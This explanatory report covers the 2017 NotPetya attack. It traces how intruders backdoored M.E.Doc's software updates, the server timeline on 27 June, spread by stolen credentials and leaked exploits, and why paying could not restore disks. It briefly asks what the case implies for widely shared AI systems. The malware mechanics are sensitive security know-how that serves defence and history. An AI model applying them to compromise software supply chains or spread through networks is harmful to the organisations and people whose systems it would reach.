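# NotPetya and the hijacked M.E.Doc updates: how harm spreads through trusted software channels, and what this implies for AI systems

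## What happened on 27 June 2017

NotPetya is malicious software that spread through company and government networks on 27 June 2017, first in Ukraine and within hours in other countries, and made the data on the computers it reached unreadable. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, like ransomware, which encrypts files and offers the key for money, but paying could not bring the files back. The attackers distributed it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used. Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country, according to Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group. Victims abroad included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's delivery subsidiary TNT Express. In February 2018 the White House called the outbreak "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history"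 (Sobczak 2018, *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia*).

### An accounting program and its updates

Intellect Service, a Ukrainian family business run by a father and daughter, developed M.E.Doc. Firstpost's *Family firm denies any involvement in NotPetya cyber attack* reports their denial of responsibility. Customers used M.E.Doc to keep their books and deal with Ukraine's tax systems. Anyone who does business in Ukraine owes tax there, so the local offices of multinationals needed such a program just as small Ukrainian businesses did.

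Talos estimated that 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, but did not explain how it arrived at the figure. Other estimates reach 90 percent, or some 400,000 customers. Counting installed copies would understate the program's reach, because one copy could handle several organisations' accounts. M.E.Doc was little known outside Ukraine. On the evening of the attack, Hackett (2017), in *This Ukrainian Company Is Likely Behind the Ransomware Wave*, described its maker to *Fortune* readers as a little-known firm.

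Tax forms and rules change often, so tax software has to change too. Intellect Service delivered these changes to M.E.Doc through an update channel, meaning the servers, files and automatic checks a supplier uses to change software its customers have already installed. A phone relies on the same arrangement when it fetches a new version of a banking app overnight. Based on the dates in a review of that year's M.E.Doc releases by the Slovak security company ESET (2017), there were at least 14 updates between 14 April and 22 June, about one every five days. No accountant's office could examine them at that pace. The full program took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and even ESET's specialists, who by then knew what kind of thing to look for, could not rule out that it contained more hidden code.

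Customers therefore take updates on trust, and security agencies encourage them to. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), the US government's official alert on the attack, identifies M.E.Doc as the way NotPetya arrived. Its first best practice for prevention is to install all available updates. This was sound advice, since Microsoft had released a security update on 14 March 2017 that closed two of the holes through which NotPetya could spread. But a company that promptly installed every update would have received both Microsoft's fix and M.E.Doc's altered files. The alert also recommends validating the integrity of software, but only in a single line that gives no method.

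A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier in order to reach its customers. Someone who poisons the flour at a mill doesn't need to break into any bakeries, so the bakers' own locks don't help. For M.E.Doc's customers, the mill was a server that their computers already contacted routinely.

### From the altered updates to the ransom note

Intruders in Intellect Service's systems hid a backdoor in the M.E.Doc updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. A backdoor is code that secretly lets an outsider give commands to a machine. M.E.Doc continued to do its customers' accounts as usual.

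A first attack drew little attention. On 18 May, ransomware called XData appeared on computers in Ukraine immediately after they had run M.E.Doc. In a post of 30 June, ESET (2017) admitted that it had misread the incident. Because XData had not spread widely, ESET's researchers assumed that the attackers had tricked individual users through M.E.Doc's built-in message service. They realized that the updates themselves might be at fault only after the much larger attack that followed.

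On Tuesday 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day holiday, the attackers used the backdoor to send out NotPetya. NotPetya was the payload, the part of an attack that does the damage. Talos used server logs and reports from Cisco's security software to date the active phase to between 9:12 and 12:31 UTC (12:12 and 15:31 in Kyiv). Nobody in the receiving offices had to open an attachment or approve anything, because M.E.Doc accepted what came from its own server.

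Most large companies could have coped if the damage had stopped at the accountants' computers. But NotPetya also spread from those computers to others on the same organisation's network, which is called lateral movement. It copied credentials (the names, passwords and tokens that prove a user's identity) from the first computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, much as a thief who climbs into one hotel room and finds a cleaner's key card can then open the other rooms.

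Offices that run on Windows usually have a domain controller, a server that decides who may log in to which machines. An attacker who steals an administrator's credentials may be able to log in to nearly every machine on the network. Losing the domain controllers can stop a whole company, because people can't log in even to the machines that still work.

NotPetya also spread abroad through connections between company networks, and did not search the open internet for new victims. ESET found that the affected companies outside Ukraine had private network links to branches or business partners there. MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), from the body that shares threat warnings among American state and local governments, likewise attributed the wide outbreak to large corporations whose internal networks connect to those of other businesses.

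Observers differ on how fast NotPetya travelled. Talos saw no organisation newly infected outside the window of a little over three hours. *More than 50% of organizations attacked by ExPetr (Petya) cryptolocker are industrial* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2017), from the Russian antivirus company's industrial-security team, places most victims in Ukraine and Russia at the end of the first day and mentions attacks in the United States, Europe and Asia only by the next morning. Each company sees mainly its own customers' computers, so neither has complete data. A multinational infected in Kyiv at lunchtime could also find ruined machines on another continent hours later without any new infection from outside.

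For the first two days, it was also unclear whether NotPetya had entered networks only through M.E.Doc. Kaspersky's analysts reported a second route, an infected website belonging to the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, and thought e-mail attachments might be a third. Talos later concluded that every installation of NotPetya had begun with the M.E.Doc update system. It attributed the reports of e-mail to some of the earliest victims having an unrelated infection at the same time. Talos's conclusion deserves more weight because its investigators had access to the servers, logs and code of M.E.Doc's developer, which analysts reporting on the first day did not.

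To get a key, victims had to pay the ransom and then write to an e-mail address, but its German provider, Posteo, shut the mailbox on the day of the attack. Cisco Talos (2017) told victims the same day not to pay. On 28 June the security researcher Suiche argued in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* that the ransom note was a lure for the media. Hours later, Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* pointed to the identification code on the victim's screen. With ordinary ransomware, the criminals can work out the victim's key from this code. NotPetya's code consisted of random characters, so the attackers could not have used it to recover the key even if they had wanted to help.

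Ransomware encrypts data and demands money for the key, whereas a wiper is malicious software meant to destroy data. NotPetya was a wiper that posed as ransomware. CISA was more cautious, saying that recovery after payment was unlikely, but the practical advice for a company deciding on 28 June whether to pay was the same, to restore its systems from backups or rebuild them.

### One piece of malware, many names

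The same software appears under half a dozen names in older documents. Petya, the Russian short form of Peter, was ransomware that criminals had spread since 2016. The 2017 attackers borrowed its code for taking over the part of a disk that starts the computer, and according to ESET they wrote the rest themselves. News reports on the first day therefore called the program Petya. Kaspersky's researchers thought the two programs were too different to share a name and called the new one ExPetr. ADMIN Magazine's *New Petya Was Created to Destroy* quotes them as giving "NotPetya" as an unofficial alternative. Talos chose Nyetya, which plays on the Russian word for "no", and ESET's antivirus products detect the program as Diskcoder.C.

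Two days after the attack, Grooten (2017), in *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain*, added another name, Petna, and noted that experts disagreed about more than the name. The unofficial name NotPetya prevailed, and MITRE ATT&CK's *NotPetya* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' tools and methods, lists ExPetr, Nyetya and Diskcoder.C as other names for the same malware. Some official documents still use the earlier name. CISA's alert is titled "Petya Ransomware", though its text explains that the malware is a new variant and behaves more like a destructive program than like ransomware.

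### The campaign against Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and war began in eastern Ukraine the same year, accompanied by attacks on Ukrainian computer systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) accuses Russian military intelligence officers of NotPetya and of earlier destructive attacks on Ukraine's power grid, Finance Ministry and State Treasury between December 2015 and December 2016. Ukraine's security service had already blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017, a charge that a Kremlin spokesman dismissed as "unfounded", according to the German broadcaster DW. Public technical evidence of a link between the December 2016 blackout and NotPetya came only in October 2018, when ESET (2018) tied the blackout malware to the group it calls TeleBots and held responsible for NotPetya.

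NotPetya disguised destruction as ransomware and entered through a software supplier, and attackers had used both methods in Ukraine before. ESET reported that in December 2016 TeleBots attacked financial institutions with a program that overwrote files. In the first wave, the attackers asked for no money and displayed a picture from the television series *Mr. Robot*. In the second, they demanded a ransom of 222 bitcoin, then about $250,000, so large that ESET doubted they expected anyone to pay. Talos had also seen an earlier case in which an attacker turned to ransomware to cause disruption after Talos's products blocked a wiper. Between January and March 2017, TeleBots broke into a Ukrainian software company other than M.E.Doc's maker and went from there, over private network links, into several financial institutions.

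It is less clear whether the attackers wanted the worldwide damage. ESET thought they had aimed at Ukrainian businesses and underestimated how far their software would spread. Talos described the targets as Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there, which would include foreign companies. ESET's reading fits the fact that NotPetya did not search the internet for victims. But the backdoor had been reporting the registration numbers of the organisations that used each infected copy of M.E.Doc. These numbers are unique to each organisation doing business in Ukraine, so the attackers could have known which multinationals were on the list and gone ahead anyway. Neither ESET nor Talos offered direct evidence of what the attackers intended.

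The attackers also gave up their control of M.E.Doc's update channel, which they could have used to spy for years on most of Ukraine's business computers. Talos judged with moderate confidence that they were unlikely to have done so unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most. The access was valuable because so many organisations ran the same program and let its supplier update it remotely.

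Many organisations now also depend on a small number of AI systems, which suppliers can often change for all their customers at once. What does each kind of evidence about NotPetya establish, and how firmly, across the server logs, the malware's code, victims' accounts, loss estimates, and the findings of governments and courts? How much of it also applies to AI systems that many organisations use at the same time?

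## Forensic evidence on how the update channel was taken over

Most of the public evidence on how the attackers took over M.E.Doc's updates comes from two investigations. ESET compared the program files that customers had received. Cisco Talos sent specialists to the developer, Intellect Service, to examine the server that had sent them. Each team saw only part of the evidence, but their findings agree wherever they overlap.

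### The files and the server

ESET's researchers compared every M.E.Doc update of 2017 using a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into roughly readable code. They found extra code in one module, a mostly legitimate file of about five megabytes, in the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The four updates between 24 April and 10 May lacked it, as did the seven between 17 May and 21 June. Date stamps inside the altered files suggest that the attackers built each one on the day of its release or the day before.

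ESET could tell from these files what the backdoor sent and which commands it would accept. ESET did no forensic analysis of the server, so it could only guess at what had responded to the backdoor.

Other analysts reached the same result from their own material. *Comparing MEDoc backdoors in 176, 186, and 189 updates* (2017), from the Ukrainian malware laboratory NioGuard, compares the three altered versions. *M.E.Doc backdoor lets cybercriminals access computers* (2017) describes how the antivirus company Doctor Web started from one customer's antivirus log, requested the module from the infected machine and found the backdoor in it.

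Talos came to suspect M.E.Doc after finding little sign of other routes of infection. *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection*, by Talos researchers Rascagneres and Maynor, reports no substantial rise in malicious e-mail, no increase in scanning for vulnerable machines and no suspicious new addresses in customers' traffic. Logs from infected computers then pointed to the accounting program. Talos was in contact with its developer, Intellect Service, less than five hours after the first call for help. Two incident specialists reached Ukraine on the evening of 29 June, and a third supported them from Britain. Intellect Service gave them logs, code and access to its engineers.

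Important evidence was missing. Intellect Service had no server logs for April or May. The intruder had overwritten the altered settings file and erased the outside machine used in the attack. Talos found that traffic had been rerouted in the same way on 22 June and 27 June. It thought it reasonable to assume that the attackers had done the same in the spring, but no record confirms this.

### From a stolen login to a command

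On the morning of 27 June, an intruder used an M.E.Doc administrator's stolen credentials to log in to the update server and, after one failed attempt, gained full control of it. Nobody has published how the attackers got those credentials. Both teams also found a web shell on the server, a hidden page that lets anyone with the password control the machine from a browser. The file is dated 31 May, after the first two altered updates. Unless someone changed that date, the attackers had another way in by April.

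It is also unclear how the altered module got into the updates. ESET thought the attackers very probably needed M.E.Doc's source code to write such a well-hidden backdoor. But ESET's own researchers read the module with a decompiler, and the attackers could have done the same. The clean updates suggest that the attackers replaced a file in individual releases, because a backdoor planted in Intellect Service's source code would probably have appeared in later versions too.

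The attackers put the backdoor in the part of M.E.Doc that regularly checks the vendor's server for updates. Every two minutes, a backdoored copy sent a request that looked like an ordinary update check, with a few details added in a cookie, a small field that normally accompanies web requests. The reply could contain encrypted instructions to run a command, fetch a file from the computer, or save and start a new program.

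The update requests went to M.E.Doc's real address. The intruder changed the settings of the vendor's web server so that it forwarded incoming update traffic to a machine the attackers had rented from a hosting company, and passed the replies back. Because the replies came through M.E.Doc's own server, they would have appeared to customers to come from the vendor.

A firewall can block connections to unknown or suspicious addresses, but this traffic raised no alarm. The security company Wordfence explains that network administrators saw M.E.Doc connecting to an M.E.Doc server, as they expected. Only the size of the reply was unusual. CERT-EU's *Petya-Like Malware Campaign* (2017) translates an early account in which the Ukrainian police put most legitimate checks at about 300 bytes and the download on 27 June at about 333 kilobytes. But M.E.Doc regularly downloaded new tax forms, so a file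 of that size could have been legitimate.

The cookie carried company registration numbers, which M.E.Doc stores with the accounts because companies use them for tax. The backdoor collected every number it found. By looking them up, the attackers could learn whose computer they had reached and what kind of business owned it, then decide what to do with each company.

According to NioGuard, the April and May versions sent only these numbers. The June version also sent customers' user names and passwords for e-mail and for proxy servers, the machines through which many offices reach the internet. With a company's real e-mail account, attackers could send its partners convincing messages long after the company had removed the backdoor.

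### The timing of the attack

The first altered update went out 74 days before the attack, but few customers can have had the backdoor the whole time. If each clean update replaced the altered module, as ESET supposes, a customer who installed every update on its day of release had the backdoor for 17 days, made up of ten in April, two in May and five in June. NioGuard's analyst was still using a version released between the altered May and June updates and found no backdoor in the module, so being late with an update had kept it off that computer.

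For 27 June itself, the times come mostly from Talos's work on the server.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8:57:46 | Earliest published trace of the intruder's session | Server log |
| 8:59:14 | Intruder gains full control of the server | Server log |
| 9:11:59 | Start of the infection window | Server log |
| About 10:30 | M.E.Doc starts NotPetya on a customer's computer | Microsoft's data |
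| 12:31:12 | Last failed connection to the attackers' machine | Server log |
| 12:33 | Original settings back in place | Date of the settings file |
| 14:11:07 | An unknown address in Latvia disconnects | Server log |
| 19:46 | Attackers erase their rented machine | Talos's later inquiries |

The infection window lasted 3 hours, 19 minutes and 13 seconds. Talos inferred this from thousands of errors the server logged when it tried to forward customers' requests to the attackers' machine and got no answer in time. The log entry Talos published for the start of the window, 9:11:59, concerns a mistake in the edited settings, so the rerouting may have begun slightly later. The errors can't show how many customers received NotPetya, because they list only failed connections.

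A backdoored copy of M.E.Doc that ran throughout the window and checked every two minutes would have contacted the server about 100 times. A copy that an accountant opened for five minutes would have contacted it two or three times. The attackers could change the interval through the server's reply, but Talos does not report whether they did.

Talos's data from customers' computers support these times, as do other sources. Reports that Microsoft collected from machines running its security software show M.E.Doc's own program starting NotPetya at around 10:30 UTC. The Ukrainian police also gave 10:30 as the time of the suspicious download, but didn't specify a time zone. They probably meant UTC, because 10:30 in Kyiv was more than an hour before the first trace of the intruder's session.

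A second piece of ransomware fits less well with the window in which the server's settings were altered. Kaspersky's *In ExPetr/Petya's shadow, FakeCry ransomware wave hits Ukraine* describes a program that imitated WannaCry, the ransomware that had spread around the world in May. M.E.Doc started it on computers at about 90 organisations, almost all in Ukraine. Kaspersky first saw it at 12:34 UTC, a minute after the server's original settings were restored. Doctor Web's log shows one customer's copy of M.E.Doc starting it at 15:41 by the computer's clock, or 12:41 UTC if the clock was set to Kyiv time.

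These copies may have received their commands before the rerouting ended and run them a few minutes later, or the attackers may have had another way to reach them, perhaps through the connection from Latvia. FakeCry used the same place in the Windows settings where the backdoor stored stolen passwords, which suggests the same people were behind both. The evidence therefore supports the time window well for NotPetya, but the attackers may have used the update channel for somewhat longer.

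### What the June update contained

Evidence published after the first reports shows that the M.E.Doc update of 22 June contained a backdoor, and that the attackers sent NotPetya through it on 27 June. This evidence does not support two other accounts of how NotPetya reached customers' computers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on Maersk written for the US Department of Energy, states in its summary that NotPetya "lay dormant" from 22 June until 27 June. The Ukrainian police and, in its first post, ESET described a malicious update on 27 June.

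ESET and NioGuard analyzed the June module and found functions for remote control, but neither reported finding NotPetya in it. According to NioGuard, the June version, unlike the April and May versions, could receive a particular type of program and start it with a particular instruction. Talos found that this instruction exactly matched the way NotPetya had started on customers' machines. If NotPetya had already been inside the update with a timer, the attackers would not have needed to reroute the traffic on 27 June.

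Rascagneres and Maynor of Talos initially questioned why they could not see the malware start when they ran M.E.Doc again. This also suggests that NotPetya came from a server that had stopped sending it. They concluded that the backdoor's commands "almost certainly" distributed NotPetya. Some doubt remains because the attackers erased their machine the same evening. Idaho National Laboratory's detailed chapter also describes a backdoor in the update and delivery through the update server, so the laboratory's summary is probably a loose paraphrase.

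For five days, customers' disks held only the backdoor, so their antivirus software could not have detected NotPetya itself during that time. Antivirus companies did not yet know about the backdoor. Even on 5 July, when the story was public, NioGuard found that only 34 of 60 antivirus products recognised the June module.

### XData, an accidental test

The XData ransomware of 18 May also came through M.E.Doc. Intellect Service had unknowingly released the second altered update on 15 May, then released a clean one on 17 May. ESET hypothesizes that the attackers did not expect the clean release, and that by the time they sent out XData, most customers had already installed it, which removed the backdoor. Before NotPetya, however, customers had five days to install the altered update, and ESET lists no clean one in between.

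If ESET is right, a routine release stopped most of an attack that nobody at Intellect Service knew about. The hypothesis would explain why XData infected so few computers even though it could spread inside a company's network with stolen credentials, much as NotPetya did later. But the attackers may have kept the attack small on purpose. ESET had suggested earlier that XData might have been a test, and the attackers could have used the registration numbers to pick a few recipients. Server logs for May might have settled the question.

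Customers' reports from the time only partly fit ESET's hypothesis. *Battlefield Ukraine* (Adamov, 2017) quotes two comments posted under a Ukrainian news story of 22 May. Both commenters knew of infections in two separate organisations, where users said the trouble began just after an M.E.Doc update. Those users should have been safe if they had installed the clean update, but they may have installed the 15 May update late or mistaken the program's routine check for an update.

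Intellect Service denied the connection between M.E.Doc and XData. It said XData had damaged M.E.Doc along with everything else on the affected computers, and that this coincidence had led people to a false conclusion. It also said it sent its files to large antivirus companies for analysis before every release. Even if it did, the check was unlikely to catch a backdoor those companies had never seen, and it would not have helped if the attackers replaced the file afterward.

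The warning was public for more than a month before NotPetya. On 23 May, ESET's *XData ransomware making rounds amid global WannaCryptor scare* (2017) reported that 96 percent of detections were in Ukraine and that XData seemed to have come through a document system widely used in accounting there. It mentioned a malicious software update as one way the attackers might have tricked users. Then someone published the decryption keys, ESET released a free tool for recovering files, and XData got little further attention. The third altered update went out 30 days after ESET's post.

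### Signatures, old software and denials

Code signing might have exposed the altered module. A signature shows that a file comes from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. M.E.Doc probably did not use code signing. Venafi, which sells tools for managing such keys, stated that the software was unsigned. NioGuard called for signed files and encrypted connections in programs like M.E.Doc, which implies that M.E.Doc lacked them.

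The Cloud Native Computing Foundation gives a different account in its catalogue entry on NotPetya, where it writes that the attackers "seem" to have compromised signing keys for the updates. It offers no evidence for this, and if the updates were unsigned, there were no such keys to compromise. ESET and Talos both had the files, but they do not mention signatures in their reports. It is also not known whether M.E.Doc checked its updates in some other way before installing them.

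The evidence is clearer that the connection to the update server was unencrypted, because ESET and Talos both found plain HTTP addresses in the backdoor's requests. The intruder rerouted the traffic from inside the vendor's own server, which would have held any certificate proving its identity and kept presenting it to customers. Venafi therefore overstated what certificates could have done here when it argued that the lack of them allowed anyone to redirect the traffic.

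The server also ran old software. htxt's *Company at centre of NotPetya/ExPetr attack was using outdated software* (2017) reports that the security analyst Jonathan Nichols found that its file-transfer program had a publicly known flaw that let outsiders read and write files. Nichols said that only further investigation could show whether the attackers had used it. A news story, *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread*, adds that the web-server and remote-login programs were also out of date. Rascagneres and Maynor judged that breaking in by several routes "would be trivial". The attackers may have used one of these weaknesses to steal the administrator's credentials, but no published evidence shows it.

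Dmytro Shymkiv, deputy head of Ukraine's presidential administration, said that the servers had not been updated since 2013. Intellect Service replied that the remark referred to a disk on which it stored M.E.Doc's updates, according to Fortune's *Petya-Infected Computers Can Spread Ransomware Simply by Sharing Networks* (2017). Serhiy Demydiuk, the head of the cyber police, said that antivirus firms had warned the company many times and that its staff had ignored the warnings, RFE/RL reported. He was considering criminal charges, and Intellect Service maintained that it was innocent.

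SecurityWeek's *NotPetya operators accessed M.E.Doc server using stolen credentials* reports that the company publicly denied any compromise several times during the first days of the outbreak. Yet it had accepted Talos's help by 29 June, and Talos described it as exceptionally open. On 5 July, the day after armed police raided the company's offices, its chief executive, Olesya Bilousova, told reporters that there had been a backdoor. "There was a hacking of servers," she said, according to VOA, and she said about one million computers had M.E.Doc.

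### What the attackers gave up

Talos estimated that the attackers lost access to about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses by using the update channel in such a destructive attack. It stated the loss as fact but had "moderate confidence" in its explanation, that the attackers already had similar access elsewhere or could easily get it. The server evidence neither supports nor weakens that explanation, which concerns other networks.

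The attackers may also have hoped to use the update channel again. They restored the server's settings within about two minutes of the last error and erased their own machine the same evening, perhaps only to hide who they were, but perhaps also to preserve the method for later use. According to Fortune, the interior minister, Arsen Avakov, said that police had later blocked a second attack from the same servers. If he was right, the attackers still had a use for M.E.Doc after 27 June.

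The backdoor received commands only through M.E.Doc's official server, which disguised it but also made it easy to cut off. Once police had seized the servers, the attackers could no longer control the backdoored computers, ESET's Anton Cherepanov told Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management (2017). He added that the computers would remain at risk until M.E.Doc, whose updates had delivered the backdoor, issued another update. On 7 July, Bilousova gave the cyber police update 190, which removed the backdoor, so that they could check it before customers received it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc developer issues safe update* (2017).

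## Malware analysis of how it spread and destroyed data

NotPetya reached M.E.Doc's customers as a single program file, and security researchers began publishing analyses of it the same day. They used reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program's instructions do. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, read the code and ran it in a laboratory for its *Malware Initial Findings Report* (2017), issued three days after the attack. A date stamp in the file suggests that the attackers built it on 18 June, four days before the last altered M.E.Doc update, though they could have faked the stamp.

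### Two ways through a network

NotPetya used stolen credentials to spread. It carried a modified copy of Mimikatz, a freely available tool that extracts user names and passwords from Windows, and it also looked for logins the user had saved for remote servers. After copying itself to another machine, it started the copy with PsExec or Windows Management Instrumentation, ordinary tools that administrators use to run programs on remote computers.

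NotPetya also carried EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two pieces of code, called exploits, that used programming flaws in an old version of Windows file sharing to get into machines without a login. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). Microsoft had released the patch against both on 14 March, a month before the leak and 105 days before NotPetya.

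The patch fixed the file-sharing flaw but did not prevent the malware from using stolen passwords. NotPetya could still infect a fully updated computer by logging in with a valid administrator's password. NETSCOUT's *Patching Not Enough to Stop Petya* made this point when most reports were comparing the outbreak with WannaCry, which a patch did stop.

CISA calls credential theft the most effective of NotPetya's methods "in most cases", but gives no counts to support this. US-CERT had inferred from the code that NotPetya spread with stolen credentials, and said its analysts had not directly observed this in the laboratory. CISA's ranking is still plausible, because many companies had had three months to install the patch by late June, while any large Windows network has administrators whose passwords work on many machines.

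Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a different account in February 2018. In a statement included in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), it reasoned that all the victims' machines must have been unpatched because Microsoft had patched both exploits. But patched machines could also have been infected if NotPetya could log in with a password. The Centre also said that the ransom note showed no personal identifier, when it showed a useless one. The American documents are more reliable on technical details.

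Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, 95 percent of which have the March patch, and one administrator account is valid on all of them. Using only the exploits, NotPetya can reach the 50 unpatched computers. If it finds the administrator's credentials on the first computer, it can reach all 1,000. Patching 99 percent of the computers would cut the number exposed to the exploits to 10, but NotPetya could still reach all 1,000 with the credentials.

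NotPetya could also use the exploits to obtain the account's credentials. Suppose that the first infected computer is patched and holds no administrator's credentials, but that the administrator has recently logged in to 20 others, scattered at random through the company. NotPetya can use the exploits to enter the 50 unpatched computers and search each of them for credentials. The chance that the administrator has recently logged in to at least one of those 50 is about 65 percent. If so, NotPetya can use the administrator's credentials to spread to the 950 patched computers as well.

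Few real networks are as open as this one. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) studied a Windows network of 3,791 systems and mapped which computers held administrator credentials that worked on others. From the average computer, an intruder who stole new credentials at every step could reach fewer than three others. But the map covered only accounts that belong to individual machines, not the more powerful accounts that work across the network. When an administrator logs in with one of those, the credentials stay in the computer's memory, and Powell identifies this as the main way intruders get them. How far NotPetya spread inside a company therefore depended on who had administrator rights on which computers, and where those people had recently logged in.

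Merck reported that NotPetya infected roughly 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. Powell cites an estimate that human intruders take two hours on average to reach a second computer, and considers even that little time for defenders to react.

### Why payment could not restore a disk

NotPetya damaged data in two stages. It first encrypted files of selected types with a key it generated on the spot. It then spent an hour trying to spread before restarting the computer. If it had obtained administrator rights, it encrypted the Master File Table after the restart. Windows uses this index to find files on the disk, so without it even undamaged files become hard to find.

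After the second stage, NotPetya displayed the ransom demand and the victim's random identifier. It had generated the key for the index separately, so nobody could derive the key from the identifier.

A reader of Kaspersky's analysis objected that a random identifier could still work if the attackers kept a table matching identifiers to keys. NotPetya would have had to send the attackers each key to fill that table. US-CERT says that the malware stored the key on the victim's disk and does not mention it sending the key anywhere. US-CERT concluded that the attackers could not reproduce the key. Victims also could not send their identifiers after Posteo closed the mailbox.

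For the files encrypted in the first stage, NotPetya left a text file containing a second, longer code. F-Secure's *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* reports that decryption would work if the victim could obtain the right key from the program's author. In US-CERT's laboratory, however, the text file contained the unprotected file key, which would have let victims decrypt these files without anyone's help. US-CERT noted that this contradicted several other published analyses.

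A test in July 2017 supported F-Secure's view. People claiming to be the attackers offered to sell a key for all encrypted files for 100 bitcoin, about $250,000 at the time, and the technology site Motherboard asked them to prove they had it. ESET's Anton Cherepanov infected a test computer and supplied an encrypted Word document, and the sellers decrypted it correctly and returned it about two hours later. The document was only about 200 kilobytes, and Cherepanov and Suiche both warned that faults in NotPetya might prevent the decryption of files larger than a megabyte. The sellers did not respond when Motherboard sent a second file. Their key also would not have repaired the disk's index.

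Researchers later recovered many disks without the attackers' help. The second stage scrambled data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bytes, but a programming mistake made the stream repeat after only four megabytes. Someone who knows an encrypted file's original contents can work out the part of the stream that scrambled it and use that part to unscramble other files. *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* describes how CrowdStrike, a security company, did this using almost 340,000 files from ordinary Windows installations, because victims' computers contain identical copies of many of these files.

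On a test disk, CrowdStrike recovered 995 of 1,000 files. It also examined several disks from real victims and, on all but one, reconstructed between 74 and 98 percent of the stream and decrypted almost all the files. The work often needed manual help, so the method would have been little use to a company with thousands of disabled computers. But the British statement went too far in claiming that victims had no means of recovering their data, even though they could not recover it by paying.

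### Was destruction the aim?

The failure of the payment system doesn't by itself show what the attackers wanted, because a careless criminal could write the same faulty program as a saboteur. Suiche based much of his case for sabotage on a comparison with the Petya of 2016, which saved the parts of the disk it changed so that it could restore them. NotPetya overwrote 18 small blocks near the start of the disk without saving them. Suiche acknowledged that those blocks contain nothing important on most computers, which weakens this evidence. US-CERT also found that NotPetya kept a copy of the original startup code, presumably to restore it after payment.

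Suiche also found that NotPetya erased the first ten blocks of the disk if it detected Kaspersky's antivirus program or failed to install its own startup code. This is harder to explain as extortion, because a criminal seeking payment gains nothing from erasing those blocks, and the computer may then be unable to start up and show the ransom demand.

The payment system was also poorly designed for making money. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) records that all victims had to pay the same $300 to one Bitcoin address. The attackers therefore could not tell from the payments who had paid, and they depended entirely on one public mailbox. Ransomware earns money only while victims believe that paying works, so its operators usually try to maintain that belief. McDonald, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, cite figures from the second half of 2019 in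 which 98 percent of companies that paid received a working decryption tool.

Errata Security's *NonPetya* (2017) accepts that NotPetya was a wiper in effect but finds no evidence that anyone planned it that way. It argues that ransomware is often badly written, because developers test the parts they care about and neglect the rest. Half of all ransomware, it estimates, relied on a single e-mail address, as NotPetya did. It adds that the damage to Ukraine could have been luck, because the attackers had happened upon a program that nearly every large organisation there used. F-Secure's researchers also saw signs of haste, such as NotPetya's ability to reinfect a computer and encrypt its files twice. They called it "almost fully functional ransomware", though one of them later said that he no longer ruled out a state attack.

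A commenter on Errata Security's post objected that the attackers had broken into a software company and built a spreading mechanism that worked well, yet apparently never tried to decrypt a single disk. One test would have shown that the identifier was useless. This is good evidence that they did not care whether victims got their data back, but it does not prove that they wanted the data destroyed.

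Later in 2017, Microsoft still considered the question unsettled and noted that the attackers had emptied their Bitcoin wallets in July. MITRE ATT&CK now states flatly that they never intended the data to be recoverable. The stronger reasons for believing this come from outside the code: the TeleBots group had used a ransom demand as cover before, and the attackers were willing to give up M.E.Doc's update channel for a few thousand dollars at best. Together with the erasing function, these facts make destruction the more likely aim.

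### How many machines, and how much damage

The best-known figures for how many computers NotPetya reached come from telemetry, the reports that security software sends back to its maker, because the number can't be worked out from the code. On the first day, Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered NotPetya and saw infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports that Microsoft's later total was fewer than 20,000 machines worldwide, more than 70 percent of them in Ukraine. Most ran Windows 7, an older version of Windows.

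These totals are far too low as a count of infections. According to a summary from the New Jersey Courts, NotPetya infected over 40,000 machines at Merck alone, twice Microsoft's figure for the whole world. Microsoft's ransomware statistics cover computers that run its own security products and report detecting or blocking an attack. The count can therefore include computers on which the software stopped NotPetya, and it omits ruined computers that ran another company's antivirus. Ukraine's share may also be wrong, because a single multinational missing from the data could have had more infected machines than the data records for all of Ukraine. The telemetry does show that NotPetya reached many countries and hit Ukraine hard.

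WannaCry, which had spread six weeks earlier, infected hundreds of thousands of computers. Like NotPetya, it used EternalBlue, but it searched huge ranges of internet addresses for vulnerable machines and so spread from one unprotected organisation to the next. NotPetya searched only the networks it was already in. *Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two to outbreaks of disease. It concludes that the number of patched machines mattered most in containing WannaCry, while containing NotPetya required a company to divide up its network and quickly cut off administrators' access. Microsoft found that NotPetya was less widespread than WannaCry but did more damage to the organisations it affected.

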